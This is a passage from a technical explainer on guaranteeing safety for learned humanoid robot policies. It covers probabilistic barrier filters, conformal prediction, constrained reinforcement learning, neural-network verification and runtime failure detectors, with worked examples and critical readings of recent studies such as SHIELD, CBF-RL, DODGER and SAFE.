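The first row describes the robot in the aisle when it is 1.00 m from the person and walking at 1.0 m/s. A worst-case calculation with the same D and α = 0.99 allows for a 5 cm loss at every step, so it guarantees only that h never drops below −5 m, which is useless in an aisle.

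Mestres and colleagues limit the probability that a step violates the CBF condition, instead of limiting the average. If each step meets the condition with a probability of at least 90%, the robot stays safe for 20 steps with a probability of at least 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This bound allows up to 88% of runs to fail, but far fewer failed in their simulations, so it is very conservative.

Another test used a four-legged Unitree GO2 on a sloping ramp covered with slippery plates, with the disturbance estimated from 5,000 recorded steps. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of its 1 m wide lane. With the probabilistic filter, it succeeded in four of five runs. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 66% (at 95% confidence). An external camera system measured the robot's position, so the test did not include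 errors in the robot's own perception.

### SHIELD: learning how a humanoid departs from its commands

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) applied Freedman's bound to a Unitree G1. Their filter requires no knowledge of how the robot's walking policy works and changes only the velocity command that the policy receives.

The reduced-order model is a point with a heading that moves exactly as commanded. To measure how far the real robot departs from this model, the researchers recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles for each of two controllers, Unitree's own and one they had trained themselves. They then trained a neural network that uses the last four states and commands to predict the next departure. The network generates many plausible departures, and the software calculates their average and variance.

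The software first subtracts the average departure from the command. For example, if the robot tends to drift left at 5 cm/s, the software shifts the command 5 cm/s to the right. The safety filter then finds the nearest command that meets the stochastic CBF condition. The curvature of h means that random scatter lowers its expected value, so the filter evaluates h at the expected position and subtracts a correction that grows with the variance in the direction of the obstacle.

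The user chooses an acceptable K-step exit probability. Every K steps, the software uses the current h and the limits D and σ to calculate the α needed to achieve it. For D, Yang and colleagues used twice the change in h over one footstep, because the length of a stride limits how far the robot can stray. For σ, they used the largest value in their data. The filter runs at 100 Hz, but the average and variance it uses are updated only about every 1.2 s (0.83 Hz).

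In simulation, a point moved among randomly placed obstacles at 0.5 m/s while random disturbances pushed it off course. The researchers ran 100 trials, each lasting 2,000 steps (20 s). The share of steps outside the safe set stayed well below the probability of leaving it that the researchers had allowed, and the point travelled further when they allowed more risk. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the allowed probability applies to windows of ten steps, and a window fails if any step in it is unsafe. If the violations were brief, the share of failed windows could be up to ten times the share of unsafe steps.

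The real G1 detected obstacles with its lidar and treated each as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m. When it followed its planned path without a safety filter, it touched obstacles because it did not track the path accurately. An ordinary CBF filter either let the robot collide or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long. With SHIELD, it walked past one or several obstacles without contact. Outdoors, it avoided people both when an operator steered it straight towards them and when they came too close while it was standing. Yang and colleagues give no trial counts or failure rates for these tests, so they are demonstrations rather than statistical evidence.

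The theorem covers only one obstacle. With several obstacles, h no longer has the shape that the variance correction requires, and the researchers leave this case to future work. The theorem also assumes that the obstacle positions are correct, so it covers random errors in the robot's movement but not in its perception.

Finally, the theorem requires the true average and variance, but the software estimates both from data, which can leave out rare events. A type of stumble that happens once an hour has only about a 10% chance of occurring in six minutes of recording.

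### From a tenth of a second to an hour

A K-step safety probability can sound more reassuring than it is, because K steps may last very little time. Ten steps at 100 Hz last 0.1 s, so an hour contains 36,000 such windows.

Yang and colleagues extend their guarantee by adding up the risks of successive windows. This uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

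| Bound per 0.1 s window | Bound for one hour |
|---|---|
| 1% | no information (the sum reaches 100% after 10 s) |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | no information (the sum reaches 100%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.6% |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | one in a million |

A risk of one in a million per hour, close to what standards require for many safety functions, therefore needs a bound of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for each window. Any bound above 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ gives no information about the risk over an hour. Even the "1 in 26,000" in the earlier table, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, is too weak.

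With the same illustrative values for D and σ, h must be at least 0.51 m at the start of the window for the formula to give 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, even with α = 1, when the filter doesn't let the expected h fall at all. At 1.0 m/s, the robot would have to be at least 1.34 m from the person, compared with 0.83 m under perfect conditions. It can come closer only by slowing down or accepting a higher risk.

Designers can relax the requirement if the robot is rarely near people. If it spends two minutes of each hour close to them and the risk is negligible the rest of the time, only 1,200 windows per hour count, and each may carry a risk of 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The robot must still detect when it is close to someone.

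No realistic amount of walking could confirm such numbers directly, since six minutes contain only 3,600 windows. The numbers are calculated from D and σ, so the bound no longer holds if the true D is larger than assumed.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of past errors to set a limit that a new error will stay below with a stated probability. It does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, and it treats the predictor as a black box, so it also works with neural networks.

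Suppose engineers measure the error in the robot's distance estimate in 19 randomly chosen encounters. In order of size, the errors in centimetres are:

1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 31.

They want a limit that the next error has at least a 90% probability of staying within. To find it, they add one to the number of errors, multiply by the desired probability and round up. With 19 errors, this gives (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the limit is the 18th smallest error, 17 cm.

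This is because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being among the 18 smallest is 18 in 20. This requires the data to be *exchangeable*, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines to mean that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Encounters drawn at random from the same warehouse on ordinary days may come close to meeting this condition, but twenty successive camera frames of one person do not, because each error resembles the one before it.

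For 95%, the rule selects the largest of the 19 errors, 31 cm. For 99%, it would need the 20th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the method can give no finite limit. A finite 99% limit would take at least 99 encounters, and a limit that fails only once in a million times would take 999,999.

The 90% is also an average. Another set of 19 encounters would give a different limit, whose true coverage could easily be several percentage points above or below 90%. Coverage may also be 99% in good light and far lower in glare, as long as it averages 90% over all encounters.

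A conformal limit can replace the worst-case limit on perception errors in a safety filter. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, compute such a limit for the error in the state estimate and build it into the filter's safety calculation. They obtain a minimum probability that the true state, not just the estimate, stays safe for a limited time. They illustrate the method with a single obstacle-avoidance example.

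### Regions around a moving person

Conformal prediction can also estimate the regions a person may soon occupy. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this for people working beside a fixed robot arm. From two seconds of camera images, the software predicts the positions of 13 body joints over the next 0.4 s and draws a sphere around each. The radius is the software's neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, multiplied by a factor from the calibration data. The arm continues only if it can still stop before reaching any region the person might occupy.

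The typical region had less than a seventh of the volume of one based on the usual safety assumption that any part of the body may move at 2 m/s in any direction, so the arm has to stop less often. The researchers had calibrated each sphere to miss its joint in 0.01% of cases, but the miss rate in the test data was 0.016%.

The arm checks its plan 250 times a second, or 900,000 times an hour. Limiting dangerous failures to one in a million hours by calibration alone would require each check to have a failure probability of only about 10⁻¹². Thumm and colleagues instead estimated two probabilities separately: that a prediction fails, and that a failed prediction leads to contact. They collected 436 failed predictions, then placed them at random positions around a simulated arm 265 billion times. Four placements led to contact that the safety check had not prevented. They calculated a dangerous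 failure rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence.

That confidence applies only to the test conditions, in which the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. All the test motions came from one person in a public dataset, and the calibration data came from another. Repeating the placements billions of times makes the second probability very precise for those 436 failures, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that the person in the tests never caused.

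The method also assumes exactly one person is present, and the researchers removed movements faster than 2 m/s from the data. They say exchangeability is unlikely to hold in unseen situations and plan to use more varied data. In tests with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report the number of tests.

A humanoid's cameras sway as it walks, which would add further errors that a calibration made with fixed cameras would not cover.

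### When conditions change

Suppose the robot's lens gets dirty and every distance error doubles. The 17 cm limit now covers only errors that used to be 8.5 cm or less. Of the 19 errors, 11 were that small, so coverage drops from 90% to about 58%. The robot keeps using the old limit, and the basic method does not detect the change.

Poor coverage can have other causes too. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a filter that uses a neural network to choose its safety margin. The filter fell slightly short of its 99% target because the network's estimates were imperfect. According to the paper, a distribution shift would also weaken the method, since several parts depend on data collected beforehand.

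Gibbs and Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method keeps adjusting itself according to how often its predictions miss. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that changes the margin directly:

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − target miss rate),

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and η = 1 cm, the margin grows by 0.9 cm after each miss and shrinks by 0.1 cm after each success. The two balance out when one prediction in ten misses.

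This works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, if the errors have an upper limit and the margin starts between zero and that limit. If no error exceeds 1 m, the number of misses is always within 101 of 10% of all predictions. Over 10,000 predictions, the miss rate is between about 9% and 11%. Over 500 predictions, it could be as high as 30%.

The method restores this long-run average but not the probability at any given moment. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the long-run average a weaker guarantee. Suppose the margin is 17 cm and people suddenly move so differently that every error is 1 m. The robot will miss 93 times in a row before the margin is large enough. At ten predictions a second, that takes more than nine seconds, long enough for a collision. The robot also has to see where people went, or it can't tell whether it missed.

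Constantly adjusting the margin can worsen coverage at individual moments even when conditions are stable, because the margin never settles. Gui and colleagues calculated when this is unavoidable. Suppose the miss rate over T predictions must be within a certain distance of its target. If that distance shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can meet the requirement and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on data whose distribution never changes. If the distance must shrink faster, coverage at individual moments necessarily gets worse.

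*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive margin to steer a robot through crowds. The software predicts each pedestrian's path 12 steps ahead and keeps a separate margin for each step, since predictions further ahead are less accurate. It then checks the planned route against these margins. If the route fails, the software checks whether the robot can wait, slow down or brake along a different path. If none of these options passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the software records that it had no certified option.

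Their theorem limits the share of time that the robot is too close to someone. The upper limit is the sum of three terms: the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of moments when the software has lost track of a nearby person or has no certified option. The third term accounts for undetected people, but the theorem does not limit how many there are. The second term shrinks very slowly. At ten updates a second, it only roughly halves between the first hour and the end of the first year of continuous operation.

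Guo and colleagues simulated three kinds of crowd with 4 to 12 pedestrians, running ten trials for each setting. The robot reached its goal in at least 80% of the trials and collided in at most 10%. In a further test with eight pedestrians moving in random directions, the collision rate was 20%. Even if ten trials produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

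They also ran the system on a four-legged robot with its own lidar and camera, but report no trial counts or collision rates. The calibration accounts for errors in predicting where people will walk but, as they acknowledge, not for noise in the perceived positions of those people or the robot.

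## Can a learned policy be trained or proved to be safe?

The filters described so far correct the policy's commands without changing the policy itself. Engineers can also train the policy to behave more safely, as measured by fewer collisions in tests. Through verification, they can try to prove that it will behave safely for every input in a stated set. Researchers have trained full humanoids for safety, but the proofs cover much smaller systems.

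### Limiting the average cost

Many humanoid policies are trained with *reinforcement learning*. The policy tries out commands in a simulator and receives a reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase the expected total reward. The simplest way to include safety is to reduce the reward for each collision. The trained policy may still cause some collisions if they let the robot reach its goal sooner. The number of collisions depends on the size of the penalty, which is hard to choose well.

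*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps safety and reward apart. Each step also has a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

expected total cost ≤ ε,

where engineers choose the limit ε. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows rare violations. With ε = 0.01 per encounter, a policy that hits one person in every 100 encounters is acceptable. Setting ε to zero would in theory rule out collisions under the simulated conditions. But the algorithm only estimates the expected cost from a finite number of runs, and it may never reach zero.

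Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, set the limit to zero. Their policy for the Unitree G1 turns lidar data and joint measurements directly into motor commands. They based the cost on the control barrier function (CBF) condition, with h as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum. A command has a positive cost if it would make h fall faster than the condition permits. This penalizes the policy for approaching an obstacle too fast, even while the robot is still beyond the minimum distance. "Comfort" rewards encouraged it to stay 1.2 m from people and not to walk straight at obstacles.

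The researchers compared three policies in simulation, with 30 trials per scenario. The table gives the success rates.

| Scenario | Penalty in the reward | Cost limit | Cost limit with CBF cost and comfort rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging obstacle | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Static obstacles | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving humanoids | 56% | 70% | 86% |

The cost limit clearly helped. The CBF's contribution is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues describe the middle policy in one place as lacking only the comfort rewards and in another as using a cost based on distance alone.

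Training had set a limit of zero on time spent within 0.8 m of an obstacle. In ten further runs on a 6 m course, the best policy still spent 0.8 s within 0.6 m of an obstacle, compared with 1.7 s for the policy with an ordinary penalty. The real G1 crossed a cluttered laboratory and avoided a person who suddenly approached from behind, but the researchers do not report how many trials they ran.

### Filtering only during training

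Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a safety filter during training and then remove it. In the simulator, the policy proposes a velocity v, and the robot carries out the filter's corrected version, v_safe. The policy also receives a safety reward:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts are highest, at zero, when the policy proposes a velocity that the filter doesn't need to correct. The first becomes more negative the further the proposal violates the condition. The second falls towards −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by σ.

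The researchers first tested this on a point moving among obstacles in more than 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the point reached its goal.

| Training | With a filter in use | Without a filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward from 1.0% to 7.3%. The policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than a policy with no safety training, presumably because the filter had always corrected its mistakes. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement. Without the filter, the policy trained with both succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 91.9% for the policy trained with the reward alone, a difference that could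 be chance. The benefit of combining the two was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion (91.7% against 87.6%).

The paper also proves that a point with the filter nearly meets the CBF condition at every step if the time step is short. That theorem does not apply once the filter is removed.

The trained policy controlled the 12 leg joints of a real G1. The robot walked around obstacles located by a depth camera, even when the velocity command led straight into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high without seeing them, but caught its feet when running a policy trained without the CBF parts. The researchers report no success rates for these tests.

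### Dodging balls with a head camera

In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls thrown from 2 to 3 m away, which reach it in about 0.6 s. The policy receives measurements of the robot's own movement and a depth image of only 16 × 9 pixels, in which software has blanked out everything except the ball.

The researchers compared two safety rewards. *Link-CBF* checks the distance between the ball and every part of the body, and penalises the worst violation of the CBF condition. *Joint-CBF* calculates how the joint speeds would have to change to protect the most threatened part, and penalises large corrections. A further variant kept this correction as a filter after training, and the filter received the ball's true position and speed from the simulator.

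The table shows how often the simulated robot stayed upright and untouched when it had to walk back to its place between throws. In a separate check, a robot that stood still avoided only 4% of the balls.

| What the policy receives | No barrier | Link-CBF | Joint-CBF | Joint-CBF with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ball state | 96% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Image from a fixed head camera | 86% | 89% | 76% | 90% |
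| Image from a camera that follows the ball | 92% | 94% | 90% | 95% |

With the fixed camera, the more elaborate Joint-CBF reward made the policy worse. The researchers suspect that the policy could not see the ball well enough to learn such precise behaviour, and a camera that followed the ball removed most of the drop in performance. The filter gave the best result in every row, but it needs the ball's exact position, which a real robot does not have.

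Running on a real G1 without a filter, the Link-CBF policy dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, the true hit rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Someone first had to click on the ball in the camera image so that the software could track it. If the software loses the ball, the policy receives an empty image and nothing prompts it to move.

The property tested here is that the ball does not touch the robot. Because the image contains only the ball, the policy could not detect a bystander in the path of a quick sidestep.

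### Walking among moving people

When a filter corrects every command during training, the policy never experiences the results of its own mistakes. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the simulated robot carry out the policy's own commands. It still calculates what a filter would have done, but uses the result only to compute penalties. Its function h includes relative speed, so an approaching person counts as more dangerous than one walking away.

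Park and colleagues trained a simulated G1 among up to 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. DODGER reached a 95% success rate after about 114 million simulated steps. A version of CBF-RL that penalises only the most critical obstacle needed 277 million steps to reach the same rate, and one that adds up the penalties for all obstacles reached only 72.3% after 600 million. With obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s, DODGER needed 536 million steps to reach 95%, while the two CBF-RL versions had reached 88.5% and 0.4% respectively after 1,200 million. Park and colleagues had adapted both versions from CBF-RL, whose published tests used static obstacles.

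The researchers then ran the policy on a real G1 without a filter. In the one run they describe in detail, the robot reached its goal among five walking people without touching anyone, but h briefly fell below zero three times, partly because the lidar software mistook two people for one and then misjudged their speed. The researchers report no success rate over repeated runs. The training speed of 0.8 m/s is half the walking speed that safety standards assume, and one of the five people exceeded it.

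### Should the filter stay?

Yang, Werner and colleagues give several reasons for removing the filter. It must solve an optimisation problem at every step on a robot with limited computing power, it depends on noisy state estimates, and it can prevent the policy from finding efficient movements. Park and colleagues add that a filter usually uses a reduced-order model, so the robot may not move as that model predicts.

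Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, objects that removing the filter also removes the formal guarantee. The policy can still issue unsafe commands, and it can accept a penalty in exchange for other rewards. Kim calls such policies "safety-informed" at best. Kim later co-wrote *DODGER*, so the objection is to claiming a guarantee for such policies, not to training them.

Kim also simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 runs for each combination of training method and filter setting. The robot collided in 19.4% of runs with ordinary training and in 15.6% with a CBF reward. Adding a filter reduced these rates to 10.8% and 9.8%. The filter helped more than the reward did, but it did not guarantee safety. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to conflicting constraints and the time between checks. Removing a filter therefore gives up a proof of safety only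 if the proof's assumptions held.

The argument about computation seems weak. *CBF-RL* itself replaces the optimisation with a short formula, which works whenever there is only one constraint. Morton and colleagues ran filters 1,000 times a second with over 300 constraints, although on a desktop computer. The argument about perception is stronger, because *PAC-MAN* has no ball position that a filter could use. But its policy has to extract the same information from the same camera, and nobody can state a limit on its errors. In all three simulation studies that tested the same policies with and without a filter, the policies did better with one.

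### Bounding a network's output

A *neural network verifier* tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set, which tests on individual inputs can't do.

Suppose a tiny policy sets the robot's walking speed s, in metres per second, from the distance d to a person in metres. It has two neurons, a and b, which output zero whenever their formula is negative:

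a = max(0, 2d − 1)

b = max(0, d − 0.4)

s = a − b.

Engineers want to prove that the robot never walks faster than 0.7 m/s when the person is between 1.0 and 1.2 m away. At these distances, *a* lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and *b* between 0.6 and 0.8. The speed is *a* − *b*, so it must lie between 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 m/s and 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 m/s. These bounds are correct, but the upper one is too high to prove the limit because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, which occur at different distances.

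Splitting the input range tightens the bounds enough to prove the limit. They become 0.3 to 0.6 m/s for distances from 1.0 to 1.1 m, and 0.4 to 0.7 m/s from 1.1 to 1.2 m. The verifier can also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Neither neuron is zero between 1.0 and 1.2 m, so s = (2d − 1) − (d − 0.4) = d − 0.6, and the exact speed range is 0.4 to 0.6 m/s.

In a larger network, many neurons are zero for some inputs in the set and positive for others. The verifier can enclose such a neuron's output between two straight lines, which loosens the bounds, or treat the two cases separately. With 50 such neurons, there could be more than 10¹⁵ combinations of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools use both techniques and run on graphics processors.

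### Repeating the calculation over time

*Closed-loop reachability* calculates where the robot could be a second from now, which a limit on one command does not show. It bounds the commands for a set of states, uses the robot model to calculate all possible next states, and repeats both steps for the new set.

The table does this for the tiny policy, with a new speed every 0.5 s and a person who stands still.

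| Time | Actual range of distances | Range from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 to 1.20 m | 1.00 to 1.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.80 to 0.90 m | 0.60 to 1.10 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.70 to 0.75 m | 0.10 to 1.35 m |

The robot never comes closer than 0.70 m in this time, but after two steps the plain intervals include distances as small as 0.10 m. Better methods track how speed depends on distance, so their ranges widen much more slowly. For a policy running at 50 Hz, the calculation must still be repeated 250 times to cover a five-second encounter. It also needs a model of the robot, which for a walking humanoid must include the changing foot contacts.

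### How large are the verified networks?

The 2026 competition is a good indication of what verifiers can handle. In the table, a problem counts as settled if a tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
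| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 of 200 (overall winner: 123) |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The walking policy in *CBF-RL* has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, so it probably has a few hundred thousand parameters. That size alone would not rule out verification. However, the safety certificates in the competition cover systems with at most six state variables, and a G1 has 70. The VGG16 problems concern how the network classifies a single image when some pixels change, and don't involve a robot or a sequence of steps.

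Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually have billions of parameters, many times more than VGG16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and checks whether tiny changes to the input can alter the next word. The method doubles its error bounds as a safety margin because multiplying them by 1.5 had let through some false certificates, so the results fall short of a proof.

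Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program could check.

### Learned barrier functions

It is hard to find a formula for h that respects the motor limits of an arm or a humanoid, so some engineers train a neural network to provide h. Such a network may meet the CBF condition at every state in its training data but violate it at states between them.

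Kim therefore distinguishes a *candidate* from a valid CBF. To show that a candidate is valid, engineers have to check that in every state with h ≥ 0, the robot is not in collision and its motors can carry out at least one command that meets the CBF condition. In the aisle, h = d − 0.5 passes the first check but fails the second, because it leaves out the braking distance.

A simple robot model can hide this problem. When Kim simulated a point that can stop instantly, a naive rule that only forbade it from being inside an obstacle at the next step prevented all collisions in 100 trials. With limited acceleration, a similar rule failed in 87% to 93% of trials, and a CBF filter's collision rate ranged from 0% to 82%, depending on its settings and the top speed. The 1,000 random layouts in *CBF-RL* used a point that can stop instantly, so they were an easy test for the filter.

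If the robot always uses one known policy, the second check is simpler because only that policy's commands must meet the condition. The safety certificates in the competition work this way. Each problem combines the learned h, the robot model and the policy into one network, and the verifier must prove the required properties for every state within stated limits. The best tools proved the properties in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. Engineers can add these counterexamples to the training data and try again.

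Park and colleagues measured how well training alone can identify unsafe states. For a simple car model with three state variables, they compared the states that DODGER and CBF-RL had learned to treat as dangerous with the exact unsafe set from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. DODGER's set covered 94.7% of the unsafe states, and CBF-RL's covered 71.2%. The researchers used this comparison only as a diagnosis. Even DODGER's result would fail verification as a barrier function, because it would classify the remaining 5.3% of unsafe states as safe.

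### Nobody can write down every image of a person

Each of these proofs needs a defined set of inputs, which is easy to write down for distances and speeds. For a camera, the property might be "for every image that contains a person within 2 m, the robot brakes". Nobody can write down that set of images, because a formula that could decide whether any image contains a person would already be a perfect person detector.

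Most image problems in the competition therefore start from one existing picture and let each pixel change slightly, for instance by one brightness level out of 255. A person taking a single step changes thousands of pixels by far more. Another set of 100 problems moves the camera instead, by about 0.01 mm or 0.00025°, and the best tools settled 99 of them. The head camera of a walking humanoid sways by centimetres, at least a thousand times as far as the camera moves in these problems.

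Researchers can also replace the camera with an image generator, a neural network that produces pictures from a few numbers. One benchmark does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two more represent everything else that can vary in the picture. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and two numbers can't represent all the visual variation in a warehouse, such as coats, shadows and half-hidden people.

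Engineers can avoid images by verifying only the software that acts on the state estimate. They must then assume again that the perception error has a limit and that nobody is missing from the estimate. This approach does not work for a VLA that maps pixels directly to movements.

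## Can a robot recognise a situation its policy was not prepared for?

Nobody can list every image a policy may receive, so engineers also check the policy while it works. They use a *monitor*, a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when something may be going wrong. According to the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), robots outside the laboratory will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, in which their behaviour is hard to predict.

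### Unfamiliar, uncertain or failing

An alarm can mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the policy is uncertain or that the task is going wrong. Each can happen without the others. Suppose a humanoid moves boxes from a shelf to a trolley:

- Unfamiliar input: someone has hung Christmas lights along the aisle. The camera images resemble nothing in the training data, but the robot still stacks the boxes correctly.
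- Uncertain policy: a pallet stands in the middle of the aisle. If software draws ten possible movements from the policy, five pass on the left and five on the right. Both ways are fine.
- Failing task: a box slips out of the robot's hands in a familiar aisle. The robot walks on to the trolley and puts down nothing, and ten sampled movements would all agree.

In simulations for *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, two models failed in this last way. They missed the object they were meant to grasp and carried out the placing movement anyway.

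A person can get hurt even when the task succeeds. If the robot stacks every box but hits a colleague with its elbow, a detector trained on task results will count the run as a success. Published detection rates are mostly for failed tasks or disturbed movements, not injuries.

### How the detectors work

Before a neural network outputs a movement, it turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, its *internal features*. A distance-based detector stores the features from many successful runs. During operation, it calculates how far the current features are from the nearest stored ones, and a large distance means that the input is unfamiliar. *SAFE* tested a version that also stores features from failed runs:

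score = distance to successful runs − distance to failed runs.

If the current features are 5 units from the nearest successes and 2 from the nearest failures, the score is 3, which suggests a failure. If those distances are 1 and 4, the score is −3.

A pair of networks can replace the stored features. One has fixed random weights, and engineers train the other to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful runs. Their outputs then agree on similar data but usually differ on unfamiliar data.

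Other detectors measure disagreement between the outputs of several separately trained models, or between several movements drawn from one policy. A variant compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. If a policy plans 16 steps but the robot carries out only eight before planning again, the policy plans the other eight steps twice, and a large difference between the two versions suggests erratic behaviour. These methods can raise false alarms when several movements are equally good, as with the pallet. They can also miss a failure if all the outputs share a mistake.

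Sampling also takes time. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that a detector drawing 256 samples at every step took 1.45 s per step, compared with about 0.04 s for their own method.

To build a failure classifier, engineers run the policy many times, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a small network to predict the label from the policy's internal features. The classifier in *SAFE* has only one or two layers and adds less than a millisecond to each step. Training requires examples of failures, though, and later failures may not resemble them.

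Both studies set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to scores from successful runs. If new runs are exchangeable with those, the detector raises a false alarm in at most a chosen share of successful runs. This calibration does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

### Tests on robot arms

*SAFE* tested failure detectors on a real Franka arm using 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Each test used ten tasks for training and the other three for evaluation. The measure was how often a failed run received a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On the new tasks, no method did better than 64%. In simulation, the best classifier averaged 78%, the best distance-based detector 74% and the best detector based on the spread of sampled movements 71%.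 The paper suggests that failures in the real tasks may have been too varied to share a recognisable pattern.

The limit on false alarms did not always hold either. On three of the five benchmarks, the detector flagged more successful runs than the calibration allowed, probably because the new tasks were not exchangeable with the old ones.

Xu and colleagues trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. They tested several ways to score how unfamiliar a new observation is, using four simulated tasks and a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The best score came from a network that turns observations from the successful runs into normally distributed noise. New observations that end up far from the centre of that distribution count as unfamiliar.

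They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. Even with the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

The researchers also changed the conditions on the real robot. The towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, or the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The policies failed more often, but some detectors, using thresholds set under ordinary conditions, flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable. Still, a detector that flags every run in a new setting is responding to the setting and can't distinguish failures from successes.

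On average, the fastest detectors raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. In several examples, the alarm came as an object slipped out of the gripper. That is early enough to stop the robot from continuing without the object, but too late to prevent the object from landing on someone's foot.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to gain time by predicting the result of a proposed movement before the robot carries it out. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a failure detector that does not depend on the policy's internal features, so engineers could use it with a policy whose internals they cannot access.

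### A monitor for a humanoid's body

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) monitors the movements of a Unitree G1 using a network trained on normal simulated runs. The network reproduces the robot's body-sensor readings and estimates how much each one normally varies. On the real robot, the monitor compares each reading with the network's output 50 times a second. It raises an alarm if a single reading, or the average over all readings, deviates clearly more than it did during three one-minute calibration runs. Checking each reading separately improved detection because a fault often affects only a few joints.

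The researchers then staged 63 disturbed runs with pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures and sensor noise. The monitor, combined with a simple check for out-of-range readings, detected 56 of them (89%). Three older detectors caught at most 18. In 15 undisturbed runs, the monitor raised one false alarm, during a ten-minute run. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28% of runs (at 95% confidence).

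The monitor uses only body sensors, so it can detect a collision with a person but can't detect someone standing ahead. Munn and colleagues call it a monitor "rather than a formal safety guarantee".

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector that performs well in a test with equal numbers of failures and successes may be of little use when failures are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks. If one task in 1,000 fails, 1,000 tasks produce on average 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (0.05 × 999), or about 55 false alarms for each true one.

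| Failures per 1,000 tasks | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 55 |
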